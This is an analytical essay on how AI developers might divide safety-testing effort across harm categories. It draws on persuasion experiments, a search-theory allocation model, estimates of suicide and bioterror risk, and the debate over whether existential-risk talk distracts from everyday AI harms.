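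In the policy studies, 30.3% of the model's messages contained a manipulative technique when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% without those instructions. But participants changed their policy views about equally often in both cases, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change. A test that only counts manipulative phrases would therefore be a poor measure of a model's influence, though it would still show how often the model tries to manipulate people.

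These studies also give some support to the anonymous researcher. The model had the most influence in finance and the least in health, and results from India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States, so a developer can't rely on one study in one country. Researchers also can't ethically cause the harm that worries them, so the investments and supplements were fictitious. But the laboratory trial with novices had the same limitation, and developers still treat such trials as evidence.

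### AI against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that persuasion is testable. It reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026 with support from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to a persuader, who argued for a position on one of ten British policy questions, or to an AI that discussed something neutral. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes.

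The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, and debaters who had competed at world championships. The best could win £1,000. The AI models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In the first two experiments, the models moved opinions by an average of 13.9 points more than the neutral conversation did, and no group of human persuaders matched them.

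| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 0 |
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at key moments. Afterwards they were about as persuasive as an AI that had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. Much of the AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can deliver. An unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and a restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, and participants mostly could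 not tell which claims were false.

This suggests using the number of claims in a conversation as a proxy for persuasiveness, since software can count them without volunteers. The proxy would need more validation, because 13 groups are few and a future model might persuade people in some other way. The same finding also suggests a safeguard. Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion* describes slowing models to human speed and message length as a concrete measure that laboratories and regulators could take. But doing this in every conversation would make chatbots much less useful for ordinary questions, so a developer would first have to recognise attempts at persuasion.

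In the third experiment, the AI beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. The fourth tested behaviour by letting 2,888 people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the neutral conversation, they increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

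Most of the persuasive effect wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their views a second time, usually about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

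These results make it hard to argue that persuasion should be excluded because nobody can test it before release. With roughly a thousand conversations for each type of human persuader, the experiments could measure differences of a few points. Participants received £12 an hour, so a thousand 14-minute conversations cost about £2,800 in participant pay. A developer comparing its new model with the previous one would not need human debaters.

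OpenAI also requires that the capability track severe harm, and it is less clear that it does. The participants were paid volunteers, and few people outside a study will spend 14 minutes with a stranger who wants to change their mind about policy. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people a message reaches varies much more than its persuasiveness does, so reach may matter more. The fading also supports OpenAI's case, because a change of opinion that mostly disappears within a year is not irremediable. Elections are an exception because they take place on a fixed day, so an effect that lasts a week could be enough to change a result that voters may have to live with for years.

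Nothing in the experiments comes close to OpenAI's old Critical threshold, which described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. Among participants who initially opposed the position the AI argued for, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. A developer could repeat the test with each new model to see whether the figure was rising, and could decide in advance how high it would have to be before a release needed new safeguards.

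## Dividing a testing budget: a worked comparison

Even a harm that testers can measure well competes with other harms for testing time. A developer should give the next month of testing to the category where it has the largest marginal benefit, meaning the reduction in expected harm that one more unit of evaluation effort produces. If another month on a harm that kills 10,000 people a year would save 5 lives, and another month on one that kills 1,000 would save 50, the developer should spend it on the smaller harm. Giving every month to the category with the largest expected harm, or dividing the budget in proportion to expected harm, ignores how much the testing would reduce each harm.

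### What a test result is worth

Decision theorists call what a developer gains by acting on a test result the value of information:

value of information = expected loss from the best choice without the test − expected loss when the developer chooses after seeing the result

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. If it is, releasing it with ordinary safeguards will lead to 1,000 deaths. Stronger safeguards would prevent all of them, but would also block useful medical research, a loss equivalent to 50 deaths. Without a test, the developer should add the stronger safeguards, because 50 is less than the 100 deaths expected with ordinary safeguards.

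The better of the two tests compared earlier passes 90% of safe models and only 5% of dangerous ones. After a pass, an ordinary release would cause about 6 expected deaths, so the developer can leave off the stronger safeguards and add them only after a failure. Before the developer sees the result, its expected loss is about 14, measured in deaths, which is 36 lower than without the test. The poorer test has no value here because an ordinary release would cause 90 expected deaths even after a pass, so the developer would add the safeguards whatever the result.

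A larger harm can make the better test worthless too. If a dangerous model would kill 10,000 people, an ordinary release after a pass would cause 61 expected deaths, which is still more than 50. The developer should add the safeguards without testing and spend the month on something else. The test is also worthless if the safeguards are so costly that the developer would leave them off even after a failure.

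Anthropic is partly in this position. It already treats its first threshold for biological weapons as reached, so testing again whether its models help people who have basic training is worth little to the company unless a reassuring result would lead it to relax its safeguards. A test against its second threshold, which covers help in developing new weapons, could still change what the company does.

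Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with novices is a rare chance to see how much a result changes people's minds. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecaster expected 12% of the novices with only the internet to complete the three core tasks, and 27% of those with language models. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%.

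Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the results. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimate, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. Parry and colleagues also asked what their estimate would be if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% succeeded with language models and 5% without. The median rose to 0.7%. Most respondents did not expect such a result, and their median forecast was that 7% of the language-model group would succeed in a 2026 repeat.

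So the trial can change opinion, but not by much. The value of repeating it depends on whether a developer or a government would act differently at 0.7% than at 0.2%. If a developer would keep the same safeguards at both, repeating the trial might be good science but would not reduce the expected harm.

### Sixty units of effort

A simple model can show how to divide a fixed amount of effort among harm categories. Let Hᵢ be the expected harm in category i if the developer does no testing, xᵢ the effort it spends there, and kᵢ the speed at which testing, with the repairs that follow, reduces the harm. The developer chooses the amounts of effort to minimise

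H₁e^(−k₁x₁) + H₂e^(−k₂x₂) + …, where x₁ + x₂ + … = X

At k = 0.1, each unit of effort removes a little under 10% of whatever harm is left, so later units achieve less than earlier ones. The marginal benefit in category i is the rate at which its term falls as xᵢ grows:

marginal benefit = Hᵢkᵢe^(−kᵢxᵢ)

At the best division, the marginal benefit is equal in every category that gets any effort. If it were higher in one category than in another, the developer could reduce the total harm by moving some effort to the first. Calling the shared value λ and solving for xᵢ gives

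xᵢ = (1/kᵢ) × ln(Hᵢkᵢ/λ)

A category gets nothing if even its first bit of effort would bring less than λ, which happens when Hᵢkᵢ is below λ.

People searching for lost objects use the same mathematics. *Search strategy in a complex and dynamic environment* (2020), about the search for the missing airliner MH370, credits the rule for distributing effort to a paper by Koopman. The exponential curve is one of the most common assumptions about how the chance of finding something depends on search effort. As *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) explains, searchers put effort wherever the current rate of return is highest and add new areas as that rate falls.

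Now suppose one harm kills 10,000 people a year and another kills 1,000, and the developer has 60 units of effort to divide between them. The table shows the best division for four rates at which testing might reduce the larger harm. In all four cases, testing reduces the smaller harm at k = 0.1.

| k for the larger harm | Effort on the larger harm | Effort on the smaller harm | Deaths a year that remain |
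|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41.5 | 18.5 | 315 |
| 0.02 | 55.8 | 4.2 | 3,930 |
| 0.005 | 50.5 | 9.5 | 8,160 |
| 0.0005 | 29.9 | 30.1 | 9,900 |

When testing works equally fast on both harms, the larger one gets a little over twice as much effort, though it is ten times as large. The first 23 units all go to the larger harm and reduce it to 1,000 deaths a year, the same as the smaller one. After that, the developer should split every further unit equally between the two, including the sixty-first. *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans* (2022) proves a matching result for search, that when effort works equally fast everywhere, any extra effort is spread evenly over the area already searched.

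Dividing the 60 units in proportion to expected harm, with 54.5 for the larger harm and 5.5 for the smaller, would leave about 620 deaths a year, roughly twice as many as the best division. Spending everything on the larger harm would leave about 1,025. An even split would leave about 550, so in this case a developer that ignored severity altogether would do better than one that followed it proportionally. But if k is 0.02 for the larger harm, the proportional split is almost as good as the best one, and the even split is much worse.

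The larger harm's share first rises and then falls as testing becomes less effective against it. It gets more at k = 0.02 than at 0.1 because 41.5 units of testing would still leave much of it. At k = 0.005, the marginal benefit starts at 50 deaths per unit for the larger harm and 100 for the smaller, so the first 6.9 units go to the smaller one. The larger harm then gets most of the rest, because the benefit of further testing for it hardly declines. At k = 0.0005, the two harms get about equal shares. A developer that knows only that a harm is hard to reduce therefore can't tell whether to spend more or less on it.

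The best split also depends on the size of the budget. With six units instead of 60, and k = 0.005 for the larger harm, the developer should spend all six on the smaller harm. A small team and a large one with the same estimates can therefore reasonably choose different priorities.

The budget of 60 units is itself a choice. In the first row of the table, the last unit of effort prevents about 16 deaths. If a unit were one month of one person's time, stopping there would be hard to defend. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) addresses how much to spend on safety overall, using a model in which one planner divides a laboratory's computing power among safety, faster progress and serving customers.

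### Where the model can mislead

Under the exponential curve, the first unit of effort is the most productive. This is a poor fit for a category that nobody has built a test for yet, because specialists may need months before they can measure anything. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, invited proposals for work that included benchmarks of catastrophic capabilities in AI agents. It expected typical grants of $200,000 to $5 million over six months to two years.

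Suppose the larger harm needs 20 units of preparation before testing can reduce it, and k is 0.1 for both harms after that. With 20 units in total, the developer should spend everything on the smaller harm. With 25, it should spend everything on the larger one, which would cut deaths from that harm from 10,000 to about 6,100. A developer that moves one unit at a time and checks the benefit will never discover this, because the first 20 units spent on the larger harm bring no visible benefit.

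The division also depends on the accuracy of the estimates behind it. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) points out that an optimal search plan maximises the chance of success as the searcher estimates it, which may differ from the true chance. Suppose the developer has swapped the two harms' death tolls, so that the one it puts at 10,000 deaths really causes 1,000, and vice versa. Its split of 41.5 to 18.5 then leaves about 1,590 deaths a year instead of 315, whereas an even split leaves about 550 whichever harm is larger. If the developer thinks each harm is equally likely to be the larger, the even split is the best choice. Uncertainty about which harm is larger is therefore a reason to spread effort, at least when testing works about equally fast on both.

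Some experimental evidence suggests that considering both likelihood and severity helps when the budget is small. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) used 824 recorded attempts by an AI agent at 70 airline customer-service tasks. They gave each task a fixed impact score, from 1 for looking something up to 5 for an irreversible action. Their method estimates how likely the agent is to fail a task from features such as whether the task involves a payment, and updates the estimate after every trial. It tends to choose tasks where the product of impact and estimated failure rate is high, but still tries some whose failure rate is uncertain.

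With 50 trials, the method found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a tester with perfect foresight could have found, while running the tasks in turn found 25%. A rule based on failures alone, without impact, found 66%. Multiplying the impact score by the failure rate so far found 82%, so most of the gain did not need the more elaborate method. By 700 trials the gap had narrowed, with the method at 99.7% and running the tasks in turn at 81%, because even a tester who chose blindly had by then run most of the recorded attempts.

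Maji and Ghose Chowdhury count every failed trial toward the score, so a task that fails five times in a row counts five times. But a developer repairing the agent learns much less from the fifth failure than from the first. The impact scores are also ranks, and nobody has shown that an irreversible mistake is five times as bad as a failed lookup. The experiment is good evidence about finding serious failures on a limited testing budget, but it doesn't show how much harm the testing would remove.

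Software testing has a similar gap between failures found and harm prevented. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) objects to the common practice of choosing tests to minimise the number of defects left in a program. Some parts of a program may have many defects that users rarely encounter, and fixing them adds little to the program's reliability in use. A safety team that measures success by the number of jailbreaks or bad replies it finds could make the same mistake.

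### Suicidal users and human-caused epidemics

Estimates for real harm categories are far rougher than the figures in the model. Suicide and epidemics are among the few with published numbers that allow even a crude comparison.

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI gave only the percentage, which The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied to roughly 800 million weekly users to get 1.2 million people. OpenAI described its 0.15% estimate as an initial analysis and warned that small differences in measurement can change it significantly. Its detection system accepts some false positives to miss fewer real cases. OpenAI's *An update on our mental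 health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new percentage.

The only estimates for epidemics are forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports on a 2025 panel of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters, who estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to solve problems in virology experiments. Most of the panel did not expect AI to match such a team before 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it already did.

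The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% is 1.2 percentage points. Multiplying that by 100,000 deaths gives 1,200 expected deaths a year added by AI through epidemics. This is a minimum because the forecast covers all epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. ChatGPT's expected harm from suicide would equal this minimum if using it caused one extra death a year for every 1,000 of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly figure.

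One in 1,000 is not obviously too high or too low. If 10 in 100,000 users die by suicide each year, as in the earlier trial example, that is about 80,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. An extra 1,200 deaths would be a rise of 1.5%. No ordinary trial could detect a rise that small, so the suicide toll could exceed the epidemic figure without anyone being able to show it.

### What could reverse the order

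The size of an epidemic may matter most. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the risk from lone attackers and very small groups by multiplying a chain of factors:

1. the number of people with a given level of scientific training;
2. the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory;
3. the share who would not be caught or stopped;
4. the share who would try in a given year;
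5. the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic;
6. the deaths if it does, which he put at 2.5 million.

Righetti then supposed that AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers to plan. The yearly chance of such an epidemic rose from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave median estimates of 2,000 and 8,000. All these figures are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the 14,000 figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths, and is so lopsided that the average probably lies well above the median of 14,000.

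Other evidence points the other way. Parry and colleagues ran their survey after o3 had met the condition that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%, yet the median answer was again 0.3%. The two surveys are not strictly comparable, because the respondents were different and the later question also covered outbreaks causing $1 trillion of damage. Still, forecasters probably become less impressed by a test once they see a model pass it. Answers to the later survey also varied enormously, with a quarter of respondents putting the yearly chance at 0.005% or lower and another quarter at 1% or higher.

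*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full study of the 2025 panel, reports that experts brought their estimate back down to 0.4% when assuming that developers protect their models against misuse and that the law requires companies selling synthetic DNA to screen orders. That is 0.1 percentage points above the baseline, or 100 more expected deaths a year at the minimum size.

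The next table shows how many people there would have to be in OpenAI's weekly group, per extra suicide a year, for the two harms to be equal.

| Estimate of what AI adds to epidemics | Extra expected deaths a year | One extra suicide a year for every |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 12,000 | 100 people |
| Righetti's reviewers | 6,000 | 200 people |
| Forecasting Research Institute, without new safeguards | at least 1,200 | 1,000 people |
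| Parry and colleagues, if a new trial found fivefold uplift | about 400 | 3,000 people |
| Forecasting Research Institute, with safeguards and DNA screening | at least 100 | 12,000 people |

At one in 100, suicide would almost certainly be the smaller harm, since ChatGPT would have to raise the number of suicides among its users by 15% to make it the larger one. At one in 12,000, a rise of about 0.125% would be enough.

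Whether ChatGPT causes more suicides than it prevents is unknown. OpenAI's 0.15% is the share of users who bring suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT. Most of them presumably had those thoughts already, and some of the conversations may save lives. How many deaths the chatbot adds depends on what these people would otherwise have done, which is the problem of choosing a baseline. The figure of 1.2 million people also covers only a single week. If six million people belong to the group at some point in a year, one extra death for every 5,000 of them would be enough to reach 1,200.

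The comparison also understates the case for suicide testing, because the epidemic forecasts cover language models from every developer, while the 1.2 million people all use ChatGPT. OpenAI can reduce only its own share of the epidemic risk. If that share were a third, the minimum figure for OpenAI would be 400 deaths a year, not 1,200.

Knowing which harm is larger would not settle which one should get the next month of testing. OpenAI's October 2025 update is fairly encouraging about what testing and retraining can achieve for self-harm. OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians and estimated that it had cut substandard replies in real use by 65%. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the share of good replies rose from 77% to 91%. In the model's terms, a 65% reduction means that k times x is about 1.05. OpenAI does not say how much effort this took, so outsiders cannot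 work out k. The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was good only 71% to 77% of the time, and better replies may not reduce deaths proportionally.

The panel thought that if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, safeguards and screening together could remove about 90% of the epidemic risk it added. Much of that reduction depends on a law, which a developer cannot enact. Testing can show whether the developer's own safeguards hold, which is valuable if they are weak and someone will fix them.

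Suppose AI adds 12,000 expected deaths a year through epidemics, and a chatbot adds 600 through suicide. If another month of biological testing reduced the expected epidemic deaths by 0.1%, it would save 12 lives a year. If another month of self-harm testing reduced the expected suicides by 5%, it would save 30. Biological testing would save more lives if its reduction were just over 0.25% instead of 0.1%, and no published evidence is precise enough to distinguish between those two percentages.

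### Ranking benchmarks by severity and coverage

An informal exercise from November 2024 tried to decide which new safety benchmarks would prevent the most harm. It covered more than 30 areas of risk. For each one, it multiplied the probability of a typical bad outcome by a severity score, then by how far existing benchmarks and safety methods fell short of perfect coverage, on a scale from 0 to 10:

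need for a new benchmark = probability × severity × (10 − coverage)

| Area of risk | Probability | Severity | Coverage | Need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo chambers created by recommendation systems | 75% | 30 | 0 | 225 |
| Power concentrated in AI companies | 65% | 20 | 0 | 130 |
| Autonomous weapons | 80% | 20 | 3 | 112 |
| Loss of human control over decisions | 60% | 50 | 7 | 90 |
| Easier access to weapons of mass destruction | 25% | 90 | 8 | 45 |

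Loss of control has the highest expected severity on the list, at 30, but ranks fourth because some benchmarks already address it. Echo chambers and weapons of mass destruction have the same expected severity, 22.5, but echo chambers are scored as five times as urgent because no benchmark for them existed. This method improves on ranking by expected harm alone because it accounts for existing work.

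The formula lacks k, the rate at which effort reduces harm. Expected severity corresponds to H, and the gap in coverage resembles e^(−kx), the share of the harm that remains after earlier effort. But a gap can be large either because nobody has tried to reduce the harm or because trying does not help. The exercise labelled power concentration "unassessable", gave it a coverage of zero for that reason, and so ranked it second. If no benchmark can assess a risk, building one achieves nothing. The exercise also proposed an index of how many companies produce the best models, which might be an interesting statistic, but a developer could not use it to judge whether its own model was safe to release.

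The severity scores are just as doubtful. Under them, a world with easy access to weapons of mass destruction is only three times as bad as one full of echo chambers. If weapons of mass destruction scored 900 instead of 90, their need would be 450, twice that of echo chambers. Scoring a typical outcome also leaves out the rare events that cause most of the damage in a heavy-tailed category. The coverage score of 8 for weapons of mass destruction is based on a single benchmark. Novices who had help from language models did far better on written biology problems than in the laboratory, so a coverage score of 5 might be fairer. That change alone would tie weapons of mass destruction with autonomous weapons for third place.

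## The charge that everyday harms are neglected

The worked comparison assumed that a developer asks where the next month of testing would prevent the most harm. Critics in AI ethics, which studies discrimination, surveillance, working conditions and other effects of AI on society, think developers choose their priorities differently. They argue that talk of catastrophe has drawn attention and money away from harms people already suffer, and that the companies that build AI benefit from this. If they are right, everyday harms may get too little testing for reasons unrelated to how much harm more testing would prevent.

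### Five premises

The objection combines five claims, and it is possible to accept some and reject others:

1. Everyday harms from AI are already happening.
2. They fall mostly on people with little power.
3. Attention and money are limited.
4. Talk of catastrophe draws both away from everyday harms.
5. Companies gain from the shift.

A well-known statement of the first claim is a reply to an open letter. In the letter, published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written an influential 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, replied through DAIR (2023), a research institute that Gebru founded. They agree with some of the letter's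 recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but object that it addresses "none of the ongoing harms". The harms they list are the exploitation of workers and the taking of data on a massive scale, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

The four critics name some of the people they mean, including immigrants who face "digital border walls", gig workers, and workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering the outputs of AI systems. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, makes the second claim more directly. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she says that Black people, women, disabled people and workers in precarious jobs feel today's harms most acutely. She was responding to Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had just left Google to warn about AI and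 had called Gebru's concerns less "existentially serious" than his own. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell says, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

Expected harm doesn't depend on who suffers. The second claim could mean that it should, for instance by giving more weight to a loss that falls on someone with no savings and no lawyer. It could also be a warning about data. If half the victims in one group report a harm but only a tenth do in another, a hundred reports from each group represent 200 harms in the first and 1,000 in the second. A developer that estimates frequency from complaints would badly underestimate the harm to the second group, even if it meant to count everyone equally.

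Blake Richards and three other researchers argued in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that attention, like money, is limited for both institutions and people, and that people take cues from one another about what deserves it.

The fourth claim makes this a charge of distraction. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, said in 2023 that calling hypothetical harms more important shifts resources and legislative attention away from existing ones. A *Nature* editorial that year, which *Big Bang, Low Bar* sets out to answer, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson come closest to the subject of testing budgets. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), they observe that major companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems. But they are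 concerned with both current and potential dangers. They argue that the prevailing technical approach is inadequate for both, and that only an approach that also studies the social setting of AI can limit either.

Whittaker and others also make the fifth claim. She thinks speculation about a conscious machine distracts people from the fact that a handful of corporations decide what AI does and whom it serves. Amba Kak, the executive director of AI Now, a policy institute, says that what really scares the companies is regulation today. Gebru and Torres go further in a 2024 paper on the movement to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. They trace the movement's values to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition and argue that its members use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. DAIR's *The TESCREAL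 Bundle*, a web page about the paper, presents it as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal.

Critics still make this argument. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Duran (2026) introduces a November podcast with Gebru by asking whether the apocalyptic storyline is a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power. Other critics are less dismissive of long-term risks. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp write that their organisation, AlgorithmWatch, takes current, medium-term and long-term risks seriously, but that both the saviours and the doomsayers miss the question of who is responsible.

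These critics mainly want changes to the law and to how systems are built, rather than more testing. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors ask for laws that make companies disclose their training data and model architectures and hold them accountable for what their products produce. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols. Some of these demands do not compete with biological evaluations. For example, a company can publish what it pays its data labelers without using any of a biologist's time. Two categories of harm do compete when they need the same people, computing or management time.

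### Whether frightening headlines crowd out other worries

The claim of distraction is about cause and effect, so each step needs evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes one version, in which talk of existential risk (the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future) increases hype and investment, and the hype then distracts from present harms. The release of ChatGPT may instead have caused both the investment and the worry. Even if the talk did increase investment, it would not necessarily draw anyone away from present harms. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from those harms, but it finds that companies' recent communications show strong concern about immediate harms that affect their brands.

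In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how such narratives affect the public. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Each participant read either nothing or five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

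The frightening headlines raised concern about existential risks. Ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate risks, ratings of those risks should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the ratings of people who read nothing. The last column gives the P value, corrected for testing many hypotheses.

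| Rating of immediate risks | Scale | Study | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 1–10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only negative change among the seven is in impact, which is close to what severity means in expected harm. The change narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. A biased hiring program might plausibly look less serious to someone who has just read about human extinction, but the effect did not reappear in the larger third study. That study's unadjusted P value implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as 0.42. Britons took part only in the second study, so the experiments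 can't rule out an effect in Britain.

Overall, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, even after they read about extinction. So the experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary people forget about bias, misinformation and job losses.

These results are much weaker evidence about how a laboratory divides its budget. A participant can rate both fraud and pandemics 8 out of 10, but a developer that moves ten units of testing to pandemics has ten fewer for fraud. Its managers might make that move without any change in how much they worry about either. The participants also read five headlines once, while a company's staff may spend years among colleagues, investors and officials who talk mostly about catastrophe. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly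 says that the result leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

Experts asked to prioritise risks did not all choose catastrophes. When Saeri and colleagues asked their Delphi panel to pick three of the 24 risks, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% the centralisation of power, and 22.1% disinformation. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality followed at 21.6% each. Fewer than a third of the panel chose any one risk, so there is little sign that catastrophe dominates expert opinion, though the panel does not set developers' budgets.

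### Laws, searches and grants

If talk of extinction crowded out other concerns, some of the harm to them should have appeared in 2023, when such talk suddenly became common. An informal review from late that year, by someone who works closer to the existential-risk camp, gathered data on policy, internet searches and funding, and the results mostly go against the charge.

President Biden's executive order on AI, announced that October, covered fraud, bias, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme risks. The British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later fits the charge better, because three of its four discussions about risk were on subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. This is a reasonable argument for one summit, but if every new body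 used it, each would leave the everyday harms to others.

In Google search data from January 2022 onwards, a rise of one standard deviation in searches for existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for copyright and 0.1 in searches for AI ethics, and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. Most of the other effects were too close to zero to distinguish from chance. These estimates assume that only general interest in AI affected both kinds of search, which is hard to believe, so they are weak evidence in either direction.

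Grants show no sign of a collapse. The Ford Foundation's grants to the Algorithmic Justice League rose from about $110,000 a year in its 2021 grant to about $440,000 in its August 2023 grant. Its grants to Gebru's institute rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. However, foundations can take months to approve a grant, so the 2023 figures would not reflect a slow change, and nobody knows how much these organisations would have received if fewer people had talked about extinction.

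More recent events suggest that the two kinds of worry can even reinforce each other. In *ModelTalk*, a ChinaTalk podcast from September 2026, the writer Jasmine Sun says that public anger about data centres merged with fear of uncontrolled AI agents after the Hugging Face break-in. She says she had been unsure this would happen, because people on the left had long distrusted AI safety researchers as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe. Her account is an observer's impression, but it counts against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of concern about AI to divide up.

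### What developers report

None of this shows what happens inside the companies. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by examining what developers publish about their tests. It scored 186 reports that developers released with their models, and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by outsiders. The scores covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A report got 0 on a subject if it contained no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result without much context, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result properly.

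Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, while outsiders' reports averaged 2.64. Part of this gap comes from the method. Reuel and colleagues found outside papers by searching for evaluations of each subject, so papers that evaluated none of them were usually left out, while developers' reports stayed in even with scores of zero. Still, 0.77 is a poor score on its own, below the level of a vague mention.

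The scores have also fallen on several subjects. Averaging the quarterly figures by the number of models gives these results for developers' reports:

| Subject | 2022 (17 models) | First three quarters of 2025 (47 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 1.12 | 0.81 |
| Bias | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Privacy | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Environmental costs | 1.71 | 0.23 |

Some of the change could come from new companies that never reported much. But Reuel and colleagues also compared successive models from the same company and found declines at Meta, Google and Anthropic. The average for bias then rose from 0.32 to 1.09 between the second and third quarters of 2025. The later quarter included only 11 models, so the rise might be a recovery or might only reflect which companies released models then.

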